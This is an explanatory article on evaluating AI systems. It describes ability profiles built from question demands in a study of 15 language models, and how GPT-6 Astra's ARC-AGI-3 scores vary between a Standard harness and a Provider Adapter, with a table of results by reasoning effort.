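The researchers then tested 15 language models. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, for example, they selected the questions whose demand for that knowledge was at least as high as any other demand. The model's ability is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 and answered 62% of the selected questions correctly. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the model's ability would still be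 4.3.

The resulting profile of 18 abilities can help predict whether a system will answer a particular question correctly. In the paper's simplified example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is 2 and the question requires 4. The profiles also separate effects that a single score would combine. Knowledge depended mostly on model size, while models trained to reason at length did better at logic, abstraction and social understanding.

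A model's profile depends on the scales the researchers choose, but not on which other models they test. Zhou and colleagues leave out working memory and processing speed because they consider them uninformative about AI, although both are among Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains. The questions are all text, and few demand much spatial reasoning or social understanding. Two pairs of demands had correlations above 0.8, so some scales overlap. Like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, these profiles give only a partial order.

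### One model with two scores

Before ranking AI systems, researchers also have to decide what counts as the system. A language model usually works inside a *harness*, the software that sends it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games. Players have to discover the rules and the goal, and they score higher if they use fewer actions.

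ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives results for the model in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
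|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness made more difference than changing the reasoning effort. Astra did better at the lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than at the highest setting with the Standard harness. The order of the settings also changed, as the no-reasoning setting beat low effort in one harness and came last in the other. However, the scores in the right-hand column are so close that their order may mean little.

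Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate progress. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra still ranks far above Sol on that harness, but by 55 points instead of 92. OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra's release, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

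The Standard harness gives every company's model the same interface, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. But people remember their own reasoning from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter, which preserves a model's reasoning, may make the comparison with humans fairer. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and are much simpler than the real world.

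In another experiment, Astra could write and run its own code, and built maze solvers and other tools for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the human players had no such help. What is best to rank depends on the purpose. Someone comparing models from different companies needs the Standard scores, while someone deciding whether to use Astra with OpenAI's software would learn more from the Provider Adapter scores.
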